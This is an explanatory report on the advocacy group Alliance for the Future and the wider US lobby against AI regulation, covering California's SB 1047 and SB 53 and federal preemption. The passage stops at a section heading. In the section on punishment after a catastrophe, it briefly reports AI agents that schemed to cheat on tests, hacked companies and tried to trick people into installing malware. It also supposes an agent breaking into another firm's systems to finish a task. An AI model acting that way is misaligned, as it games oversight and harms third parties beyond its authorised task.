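# Alliance for the Future and the wider lobby against AI regulation in the United States

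## What is Alliance for the Future, and how does it differ from other groups that oppose AI regulation?

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) is a small nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that argues against laws restricting the development of artificial intelligence. Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer who writes a newsletter on AI, founded it in early 2024 and became its executive director. Its board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, an online movement to advance technology, especially AI, as fast as possible.

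AFTF joined a dispute that had become public a year earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risk, called on AI laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Lawmakers began to draft requirements for developers of "frontier models", the most capable AI models of their time. The best-known early attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. From 2025 much of the dispute moved to Congress and centered on federal preemption, meaning a national law that would override state AI laws.

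AFTF opposed the California bill and supports preemption. Several much larger organizations have worked on the same side of one or both fights, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, and Leading the Future, an election-spending network that a16z helps finance.

### The movement and the people

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began partly as a joke. Verdon announced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the name "Beff Jezos". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its spread to investors such as Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a16z, and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Its adherents think people learn what a technology does by building it. They define themselves against AI safety, the field that studies the dangers of AI, and against effective altruism, a utilitarian movement whose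 name e/acc parodies.

It is harder to tell how seriously the movement takes the dangers of AI. Verdon and a second pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, have said repeatedly that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare and object only to letting fear determine how the technology develops. But *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau*, an investigation by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that Verdon has also professed indifference to the idea of human extinction.

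Asked at the launch whether AFTF was an e/acc nonprofit, Chau said that e/acc has positions on the meaning of life, while his organization was practical. Transformer nonetheless describes the two as "closely linked", which seems fair with Verdon on the board. But Verdon's seat doesn't show that e/acc directs AFTF, and the movement is too loosely organized to direct any group.

Alliance for the Future's *About Us* lists two other board members. Perry Metzger, the chairman, is a computer scientist who runs an AI startup. Jon Askonas teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also criticized SB 1047. Outside the board, the group lists Van Lindberg, an intellectual property lawyer, as distinguished scholar and Neil Siefring, a former senior House staffer, as senior fellow. Chau now appears under "Alumni"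 as former executive director. AFTF gives no date or reason for his departure and lists no successor.

While Chau ran the group, the newsletter Transformer documented what it called racist and sexist remarks in his posts, including some on AI policy. In a post about deepfakes, he falsely called George Floyd, whom a police officer murdered in 2020, a "domestic abuser". Chau did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

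The website with these biographies appears to be AFTF's own, although it has a generic hosting address. Its self-description repeats the 2024 manifesto nearly word for word, and its account of a January 2026 letter to Congress matches the copy in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), including AFTF's place among the signers.

### The argument of the manifesto

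Alliance for the Future set out its case in a manifesto at its launch, and its later papers mostly build on it. The group's argument starts from the claim that AI is "a process, not an object", a set of statistical methods that turn information and energy into output. AI in this sense includes both a routine that one engineer could write in a night and a billion-dollar system like ChatGPT.

AFTF therefore expects virtually every company to use such methods within decades. It argues that an agency with power to license AI would then have to supervise the software and even the formulas of the whole economy, which would be like licensing statistics. AFTF calls this "completely infeasible".

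AFTF therefore argues that the law should target harmful acts rather than the technology. Fraud, identity theft and child pornography are crimes whatever tool is used to commit them. If someone writes a C++ program to break into a computer, the courts punish that person, not the inventors of C++. AFTF also objects to restricting the technology on moral grounds, because American justice punishes culpable individuals and a restriction would penalize everyone who uses the technology honestly.

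AFTF also distrusts the motives of those who call for licensing. It opposes regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out, and it sees new agencies and licensing schemes as the usual way they do this. A rich company can have its lawyers handle a license's long safety review, but a startup may never get through it.

AFTF also supports open-source models, which developers publish for others to run and alter. It points out that the hardware to train Meta's Llama 2 could cost tens of millions of dollars, after which anyone can adapt the result. Publication thus spares other groups from paying for the same training again, lets engineers without a rich employer take part, and exposes flaws to outside scrutiny. AFTF also considers open models important for speech. It quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, on the danger of a few West Coast companies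 controlling systems that will hold all human knowledge. LeCun argues that AI has to be diverse for the same reason the press does.

The comparison with statistics is a strong argument against a federal department of AI. It is much weaker against a law with a size threshold, such as SB 1047, which would have applied only to developers of the largest models and not to the one-night routine. AFTF has to rely on its arguments about regulatory capture and open models to oppose a law like that.

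The free-speech section also includes a weak piece of evidence. AFTF claims that government policy was putting extreme political bias into AI, and cites Google's technical paper on its Gemini model, which mentions President Biden's executive order on AI. But the sentence AFTF quotes explains that Google picked outside groups by their fields of expertise, some of which the order had listed. It does not show that the order decided what Gemini would write or draw.

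### Punishment after a catastrophe

Punishing harmful acts works reasonably well when the police can find the offender, the offender fears prison, and the damage is small enough for someone to pay for. A catastrophe may meet none of these conditions. A person who uses a model to help make a biological weapon might expect to die in the attack. A company might cause losses many times its own worth, which no court could make it pay in full, and no penalty can reverse deaths. For harms of that size, critics of AFTF's approach want the law to require precautions from developers in advance, such as testing a model before release.

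"Ban the act" also presumes that a person chose the act, which is less certain now that AI agents can carry out tasks on their own. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites reports of agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The sponsoring lawmakers argue that if researchers cannot reliably prevent this, digital infrastructure and essential services are at risk. Suppose a company gives an agent a routine task, and the agent, unasked, breaks into another firm's computers to finish it. A prosecutor would have trouble naming a culpable individual because nobody at the company intended a break-in, though the victim might still sue for negligence.

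AFTF gave its fullest answer in its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), submitted in March 2025 when the White House asked for comments on a national AI plan. It said the extreme scenarios "are not backed by evidence" and dismissed the research behind them as largely "rigged experiments" by a tiny group. It also argued that real-world experience with AI was still minimal, so rules written then would be based on guesses, would certainly slow research, and might not prevent any harm. It considered falling behind a rival state a greater danger than AI itself.

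AFTF's denial has held up worst, because the incidents that the state lawmakers cite are evidence that a model can do unauthorized harm without a malicious user, which is the kind of evidence AFTF said was missing. They are not evidence of extinction or anything close to it, and AFTF could reasonably say that a society learns what to regulate from limited, openly reported damage. That reply assumes that small harms will come before large ones, which supporters of SB 1047 doubted. In *Governor Newsom*, a petition to California's governor, they argued that by the time people know the full scope of what AI can do, "it will be too late." I think most of the disagreement is about whether small harms will come first, and a list of past technologies can't settle that.

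AFTF still relies heavily on such a list. It argues that the law bans drunk driving rather than cars, and stabbing rather than kitchen knives. The car is an awkward example, because American law also licenses drivers and makes manufacturers meet safety standards before they sell a vehicle. Nuclear power is a better example for AFTF, which blames rigid, fear-driven rules for nearly halting plant construction for more than half a century. People who think of AI as a car will accept some rules in advance, but they will be warier of such rules if they think of it as a reactor that was never built.

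AFTF's recent statements are gentler than those from 2024, when it wrote of "techno-nihilists" and "fearmongers". Siefring, in *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, takes worries about jobs and human dignity seriously and accepts safeguards "where risks are credible and serious", though he does not specify which risks qualify. AFTF's *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration* also allows for "sensible guardrails", but these would protect people from misuses "as they arise", so they would still come after the harm. The gentler tone fits advice from others on the same side, such as the writer Anton Leicht, who warned in *Failing the Future* in spring 2026 that accelerationists were losing ground and needed to moderate. There is no evidence that AFTF changed its language for that reason.

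### Legal form and money

AFTF describes itself as a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for nonprofits that may lobby without limit and need not name their donors publicly. Trade associations such as NetChoice are funded by member companies and represent their interests. A venture capital firm is an ordinary business that lobbies on its own behalf.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against election candidates but may not give them money or coordinate with their campaigns (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It must disclose its donors, but it can work alongside a nonprofit that can keep its own donors private. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC, gained a nonprofit offshoot of this kind, Build American AI, which runs advertisements on issues.

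AFTF's own finances are unclear, though its manifesto complains of opponents with "billions of dollars in backing". AFTF asked readers of the manifesto for donations, but a search found no Form 990, the annual return that tax-exempt groups file. It may not have had to file one, since the smallest nonprofits file only a short electronic notice without financial detail. The search also doesn't show whether AFTF has registered any federal lobbyists, because lobbying reports go to Congress rather than the tax authorities. The manifesto quotes Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel with approval, but that isn't evidence that either has donated.

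### The larger groups

Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, list a16z among the donors who gave Leading the Future more than $100 million at its start. The firm was already active in Washington by 2024, when a Politico report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, placed it among the wealthy newcomers in a "loosely coordinated campaign" led by IBM and Meta. The firm presents itself as the voice of "Little Tech", its name for startups.

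NetChoice is best known for suing states over internet laws on free-speech grounds; one of those cases, *Moody v. NetChoice*, reached the Supreme Court in 2024. Its members have included Amazon, Google and Meta. Chamber of Progress leans the other way politically. Its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) describes the group as a center-left industry coalition and stresses that its corporate partners have neither a vote nor a veto over its positions. Partners who dislike a position can presumably still stop paying.

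| | AFTF | a16z | NetChoice | Chamber of Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Venture capital firm | Trade association | Industry policy coalition |
| Who pays | Donors it need not name | The firm itself | Member companies | Corporate partners |
| Known staff and money | One senior fellow and one scholar; no budget figure | Part of the $100 million-plus behind Leading the Future | Staff include a vice president for government affairs; no budget figure | Staff have included a legal counsel; no budget figure |
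| Main tools | Essays, comments to agencies, letters, online campaigns | Lobbying, election money, industry coalitions | Lawsuits, lobbying, coalition letters | Legislative hearings, work on amendments, coalition letters |
| Political leaning | Accelerationist; signs letters beside conservative and libertarian groups | Pro-technology; Andreessen supports e/acc | Free-market | Center-left |
| Central argument | Punish misuse, leave the technology free | Heavy rules crush startups | A patchwork of state laws holds back a national industry | Vague duties drive developers away and favor the largest firms |

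### Where the interests part

AFTF shares its complaint about big companies with groups that those companies help fund. It told the White House in 2025 that companies were using safety fears "to restrict competition for their own products". NetChoice and Chamber of Progress get their money from the industry, including its largest companies, yet Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argues that the California bill would have given the largest players an unfair advantage over startups. The same page lists AFTF and a16z as fellow opponents. Neither is among the signers of the veto letter that Chamber of Progress and NetChoice sent in August 2024, so the list shows only a shared aim.

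In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, gathered signatures for a letter supporting temporary federal preemption of state AI laws. AFTF, NetChoice and Build American AI signed it, but a16z and Chamber of Progress did not. The signers argue that small firms, unlike large ones, cannot absorb the cost of complying with many state laws. AFTF gives much the same reason in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*.

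This claim is milder than the one in AFTF's manifesto, which accuses established companies of seeking regulation to shut out rivals. The letter claims only that complicated rules suit big companies, which a trade association with big members can sign without embarrassment. The three groups signed another letter together in March, which Independent Women (2026) published. It blames "activists" with a "fear-based narrative" and does not accuse any AI company.

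The accusation also fits some companies better than others. It plausibly applied to OpenAI in 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the company wanted to work with the government, and onlookers complained about regulatory capture. But by 2024 Meta and IBM were leading the resistance to strict rules, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later became one of Leading the Future's main donors. The distinction between Little Tech and big companies has also become less clear. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* lists a16z as a member of a lobbying coalition alongside Google, Meta and Microsoft.

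Companies of that size can also try to shape a national framework, and a federal rule that favored them would be harder for a startup to escape than a California rule. AFTF does not address this possibility when it explains why it signed in support of preemption.

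## Did its campaign help to defeat California's SB 1047?

AFTF campaigned against SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The campaign probably made little difference, because better-connected opponents raised the same objections and, before the bill reached Newsom, the legislature had removed much of what AFTF attacked.

### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes involving AI. These included mass deaths from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that considers human extinction from AI a serious risk.

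According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version of the bill would have covered any model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and any model likely to do as well on common benchmarks. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning one that would make a catastrophe significantly easier to cause. If it could, it would have certified this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and avoided most of the bill's other duties.

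The bill would have required a developer that could not do so to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. The developer would also have had to test the model after training, and could not have released it if it still posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

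Wiener and the legislature's committees rewrote much of this over the next five months:

| | March | Early June | Late June | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Same, but the Division could change the operations threshold from 2027 | Same, but another state agency would update the definition, with a board's approval |
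| When someone who retrained a model became responsible for it | Never, as of May | After using over 25 percent of the original computing power | After using 3 × 10^25 operations | After spending over $10 million |
| Safety standard | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or take precautions | Give reasonable assurance of safety, or take precautions | Reasonable assurance and precautions from every covered developer | Reasonable care |
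| False safety statements | Perjury | Perjury | Perjury | Civil penalties |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a five-member board | The board, without the Division |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains the late June changes to the bill. The committee removed the exemption for models that a developer had certified as safe, partly because developers had to make that judgment before the model existed. Every developer of a covered model would instead assess the model's risks and, from 2028, hire outside auditors. The committee noted that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the bill's threshold for computing power, so the bill did not yet apply to any of them.

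Wiener accepted more amendments in August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the removal of the Division and the perjury penalty, and the change to "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the most significant August change was a different one, which let the attorney general sue only when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and no longer for careless safety practices alone. Wiener's office announced the final votes, 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

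### AFTF's campaign

After the state Senate first passed the bill on May 21, Chau argued against it in an essay in the newsletter From the New World. Chau argued that the bill would entrench large AI companies, treat open-source models unfairly and hand control to unelected regulators. Chau also wrote that it would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used." As an alternative, Chau recommended a bipartisan plan in the US Senate that put funding AI research ahead of restricting it.

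AFTF also issued a call to action. Transformer quotes its warning that an "unaccountable Frontier Model Division" with "police powers" could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Chau also made the argument in the libertarian magazine Reason, under the headline *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*.

Chau also signed the *Open Letter*, which asked Newsom to veto the bill because it would stifle open-source development. The 228 signatories included professors at Berkeley, many startup founders, three people from a16z and its cryptocurrency arm, and Verdon, who signed as head of the startup Extropic. Anyone could sign through an online form, so the signatures show a shared aim but not that AFTF worked with a16z.

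### How accurate were AFTF's claims?

AFTF was right that the bill created a new agency, but the agency had no police powers. The Division could charge fees, review certificates, write guidance and advise the attorney general, who would enforce the law by suing in civil court. AFTF could have reasonably objected that the March text required developers to incorporate the Division's guidance, which would have let the Division change their legal obligations without a vote in the legislature. In its investigation of Chau's racist and sexist remarks, Transformer called the claims about police powers and thoughtcrime false.

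The warning about prison had some basis. Chamber of Progress pointed out that a developer who lied in a certificate would have committed perjury, which carries up to four years in prison under California law. Chau also cited a legislative estimate that the bill could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in extra incarceration.

But Brookings explains that a false statement is perjury only if the defendant makes it willfully and knows it is false. The March text also protected developers who made a good-faith error about a model's safety, provided they reported it promptly and stopped operating the model until they complied. Under the bill, an executive could have gone to prison for hiding a dangerous test result, but not for merely failing to foresee a misuse. Brookings does mention a more careful version of the worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision.

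AFTF's complaint about modified models was stronger, although Chau chose a poor example. In it, a model writes a harmless introductory email and a criminal adds a link to malware. The bill counted a model combined with other software as a "derivative model", so Chau concluded that the developer could be liable for the crime. But the harm had to be catastrophic and significantly more difficult to cause without the model, and anyone can write an introductory email without one.

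Brookings, which defends the bill against most of its critics, acknowledges a real problem in the May 16 version: someone could alter another developer's model indefinitely while the original developer remained liable. The early June text set a limit on such changes, and the late June text replaced it with a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, which was 30 percent of the smallest training run the bill covered.

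Even the Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. If both numbers are about right, someone can start to change a model's behavior with about one 65-millionth of the text used to train it. A company can watch for such changes only if it keeps its model on its own servers, so the rule put more pressure on open-source developers.

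Chau was also right about startups at first, because the similar-performance clause could have covered a small company that matched the leading models with much less computing power, even though Wiener said the bill was meant only for large developers. Chau also warned that cheaper computing would bring more companies over the threshold every year.

The early June text addressed both points. It dropped the clause and covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing, so a run of 10^26 operations would fall outside the law once computing prices fell far enough. Brookings reports that lawmakers added the price test for this reason. After that, very few startups had anything to fear from the bill directly, though those that built on other companies' open models could still worry that fewer such models would be available.

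Chamber of Progress argued that the bill favored modified models over new ones, because most duties fell on whoever trained the original. Chau argued instead that the same duties would discourage developers from publishing models for others to modify. Both effects are possible, but the two groups were not using the same talking points.

### The larger opponents

AFTF joined an existing opposition. By early April, the California Chamber of Commerce was calling the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible" (CalChamber, 2024), and Chamber of Progress and several technology trade groups had also registered their opposition.

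Neither AFTF nor a16z appears among the opponents registered with the Assembly committee in June. Since a16z was a major opponent, a missing registration is weak evidence that a group lacked influence. The Chamber of Progress page lists both as opponents and names Askonas and Metzger, from AFTF's board, as individual experts. AFTF was not among the eight signers of the August letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024).

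The loudest campaign was a16z's. *Lies and deception*, an article Lovely wrote with Transformer, reports that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, urged voters to lobby against the bill and encouraged senior politicians to criticize it. Lovely also accuses the firm of misleading people when it claimed that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly cause the listed harms. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Y Combinator organized a letter in which dozens of founders claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, which is almost exactly what Chau had written.

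In August, eight members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom objecting to the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, then came out against it, citing their letter and an article by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher whose company a16z had invested in. OpenAI cited Pelosi and the other members when it asked for a veto. Ball notes in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that senior federal politicians rarely intervene over a state bill. Ball opposed the bill himself and had reason to make the opposition look broad, but his survey of it covers academics, investors, Big Tech and Congress and doesn't mention AFTF.

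### Did AFTF shape the amendments?

The amendments closely matched AFTF's complaints. Between May and August, the legislature dropped the similar-performance clause, limited developers' responsibility for modified models, and removed the Division and the perjury penalty. Many others had asked for the same changes, however, so it is hard to credit them to AFTF.

On June 14 (ALEC Action, 2024), a group of think tanks sent the legislature a letter, which the International Center for Law & Economics published. The signers objected to criminal liability, the cost and incentives of the Division, and what they called a gradual phasing out of open-source AI near the frontier. AFTF did not sign the letter. Chau's essay ended with a reading list of other critics, including R Street, the Foundation for American Innovation and the AI lab Answer.AI, which had published its analysis in April.

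The available evidence of who persuaded lawmakers points to other organizations. The Assembly committee quoted CalChamber at length when it removed the exemption and when it limited the shutdown duty to copies a developer controls. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credits Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with some of the August changes. Brookings agrees that Anthropic asked for the limit on the attorney general's power to sue.

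The best evidence of AFTF's influence comes from Brookings, which argues that misconceptions about the bill helped to change its text. It quotes AFTF's phrases about "police powers" and "thoughtcrime", without naming AFTF, as the most exaggerated version of the misconception about perjury. The phrases had evidently spread widely enough for a Washington think tank to want to rebut them. But Brookings also quotes Y Combinator on the same point and does not try to separate their effects. AFTF may have added a little to the pressure for the perjury amendment, which Brookings thinks might not have made much difference anyway, because perjury convictions are rare.

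The amendments are also an unlikely explanation for the bill's defeat, because they made it easier to support. Anthropic came to favour the bill after Wiener adopted its suggestions, and both houses passed the amended text. CalChamber still opposed it, telling legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that the bill was fundamentally flawed. The eight groups behind the August letter acknowledged that the amendments were made in good faith, but still objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. AFTF had the same objection in principle, and no amendment to a bill of this kind could have met it.

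### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

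Like AFTF, Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, and his interest in how people use AI resembles its principle that the law should target harmful acts. But AFTF wants legal action to come after a misuse, whereas Newsom wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe. He called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Newsom also faulted the bill for leaving out small models, which is nearly the opposite of Chau's fear that it would reach small companies.

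Newsom's argument is closer to that of CalChamber, which had told legislators that the bill would not protect Californians from unsafe AI. In 2025 CalChamber and two other trade groups wrote that small developers can also build risky models, and said this was consistent with their position on SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favored the bill, doubts that anyone really thought it should have covered smaller models. The trade groups did make a similar argument, though they had no obvious wish for a wider law.

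Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing the bill may not be his real ones. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, suspects that he was doing a favor for wealthy allies. It points to the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021, and names the billionaires Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as other influential opponents of the bill. It considers a16z only one of several major opponents, and perhaps not the most politically influential.

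This is the losing side's account and includes a lot of guesswork. If it is right, personal access to Newsom mattered more than public argument. There is no evidence that AFTF had such access. Tan has been sympathetic to e/acc, but any influence he had on Newsom would have been his own, not AFTF's.

### What California enacted instead

The veto delayed regulation of frontier models in California by a year and made it much milder. Senator Scott Wiener's office says that Newsom convened a group of experts in September 2024 to advise on rules for frontier models. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations, and California enacted it in 2025.

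The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the approach as "very light-touch". The main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

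SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be, and the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits before the final vote. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Under the June text of SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The bill covered only models for which that cost exceeded $100 million, so the maximum would have been at least $10 million.

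Anthropic supported SB 53. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, while CalChamber and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless the legislature made further changes. CalChamber and its allies objected that the revenue test would exempt small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Neither AFTF nor a16z was on the committee's list of opponents. AFTF's warnings about a new regulator and prison would not have applied to SB 53, which includes neither, but AFTF could still have objected that the law imposes duties on developers before anyone has done harm.

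## What has it done in Washington, and what came of it?

In Washington, AFTF has worked mainly for federal preemption, which would free developers from state laws like California's SB 53. Congress had not passed a preemption law by December 2026. The leading bill would override some state laws, but it would also give the federal government the kind of power over AI developers that AFTF's manifesto opposed.

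### The change of mood in 2024

Members of Congress were already losing interest in strict AI rules when AFTF was only a few months old. Politico attributed the shift to a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta. It listed Nvidia and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch among the other participants, but not AFTF.

The lobbyists argued that AI was mostly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, had been talking with IBM and its allies for months. In April 2024 he called licenses for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said that the dangers of AI did not include "an army of evil robots".

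AFTF also opposed licensing, but it was one small group among many. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* cites a count by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, of 462 organizations lobbying on AI in 2024, about the same as in 2023 and nearly three times as many as in 2022. Lawmakers and lobbyists judged the industry's campaign successful because no bill to regulate AI had advanced. That is weak evidence that the lobbying worked, since Congress rarely passes technology laws quickly even when nobody lobbies against them.

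### Advice to the White House

In its March 2025 submission on the national AI plan, Alliance for the Future asked for federal support for open-source models, besides preemption, for example through the military research agency DARPA. It wanted the United States to stay out of AI treaties and to avoid export controls so broad that friendly countries would buy from China. It also asked for clarity on copyright and warned that a strict reading of copyright law would put American developers at a disadvantage.

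AFTF had also begun to make a geopolitical case for open models. It argued that models reflect the culture they come from, and that Chinese models answer sensitive questions in ways the Communist Party finds acceptable. If companies around the world build on those models, AFTF argued, Chinese narratives could spread with them.

AFTF proposed fairly narrow, "targeted" preemption of state laws, such as licensing schemes and AI liability rules, which would leave states some room for local concerns. It also suggested that Washington could attach conditions to federal grants to discourage states from writing broad AI rules.

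The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan backed open models and exports to allies. It also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, which is close to AFTF's idea about grants. But it left out copyright. It also recommended research on controlling AI systems and federal testing of frontier models for national security risks, although AFTF had told the White House that most claims about AI safety lacked real evidence.

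The overlap doesn't show that AFTF influenced the plan. The White House received more than 10,000 submissions, and OpenAI and Google both asked for preemption and for legal freedom to train on copyrighted works. Officials could have taken either idea from a much larger organization.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium into their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Alliance for the Future endorsed it in *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI* the day after the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it. After the House passed the bill, the group sent the Senate's leaders a letter signed by its chairman, Perry Metzger, who argued that the moratorium would give Congress "breathing room" to develop national standards (Alliance for the Future, 2025).

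AFTF made the provision sound milder than it was. Metzger wrote that it would temporarily keep new AI-specific laws from taking effect, but it would have suspended existing ones too. Neither the letter nor the earlier statement mentions that the pause would last ten years. The provision was also much broader than the targeted preemption AFTF had recommended two months before.

On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The count somewhat overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the provision, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* called the decision "a serious loss" and thanked the lawmakers who had supported preemption. It also answered senators worried about children, arguing that states could still have enforced general laws on safety, privacy and child welfare.

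### Who would benefit from preemption?

AFTF's main argument is that conflicting state rules are hardest on small firms. A startup selling hiring software in ten states might have to write ten sets of notices and keep ten sets of records, and its legal bill would be about the same with a hundred customers as with a million. In March 2025 AFTF warned that even large, well-funded companies might struggle to comply. By July it was making the more persuasive argument that large companies might manage fifty sets of rules but others could not.

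The small-firm argument is weaker for state laws on frontier models. SB 53 puts its main duties on large companies, so most startups would gain little if Congress overrode it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, had become law, while the most demanding had failed. Complying with several of these laws should be fairly cheap for a company that already follows such practices.

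State officials object mainly that preemption would remove protections before Congress replaces them. In November 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General sent Congress a letter from 36 attorneys general, including those of Indiana, Louisiana and Utah as well as California and New York. They cited state laws against explicit deepfakes, deceiving voters and using algorithms to set rents, and laws that require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

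AFTF promised that technology-neutral laws would survive, but those laws cover only some cases. A fraud statute applies to scammers whatever tools they use. But a company that lets customers mistake an AI for a person may not be breaking any general law, so some states wrote specific ones.

Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, led 77 organizations against the moratorium. Its allies worried that the moratorium would also make a federal law less likely. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that Big Tech could already stall bills in Congress and now wanted to stop the states from regulating too. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance thought a ban on state laws would give the companies "all the leverage", since companies free of state rules have little reason to accept federal ones.

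Events since then have mostly supported the moratorium's opponents. AFTF wanted a pause so that Congress could write national rules, but Congress still had not passed them a year and a half later. If the Senate had kept the moratorium, states would have spent that time unable to enforce their AI laws, with no federal framework in their place. AFTF could argue that a pause would have pushed Congress to act, but a ten-year pause would have put little pressure on it.

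### Executive action against state laws

The White House then tried to limit state laws without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program.

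The condition on broadband money resembles AFTF's suggestion about grants, but Cruz had already used the same idea in the Senate version of the moratorium. AFTF also had a better-connected ally in a16z. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that top White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm before any other outsider when considering moves that affect AI companies. That access doesn't show that the firm shaped this order.

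An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who directs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict, and EPIC made the same objection to the agency.

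Colorado had weakened its law by then. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed, but the legislature had already been revising the law, so it is hard to know how much.

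### The coalition letters

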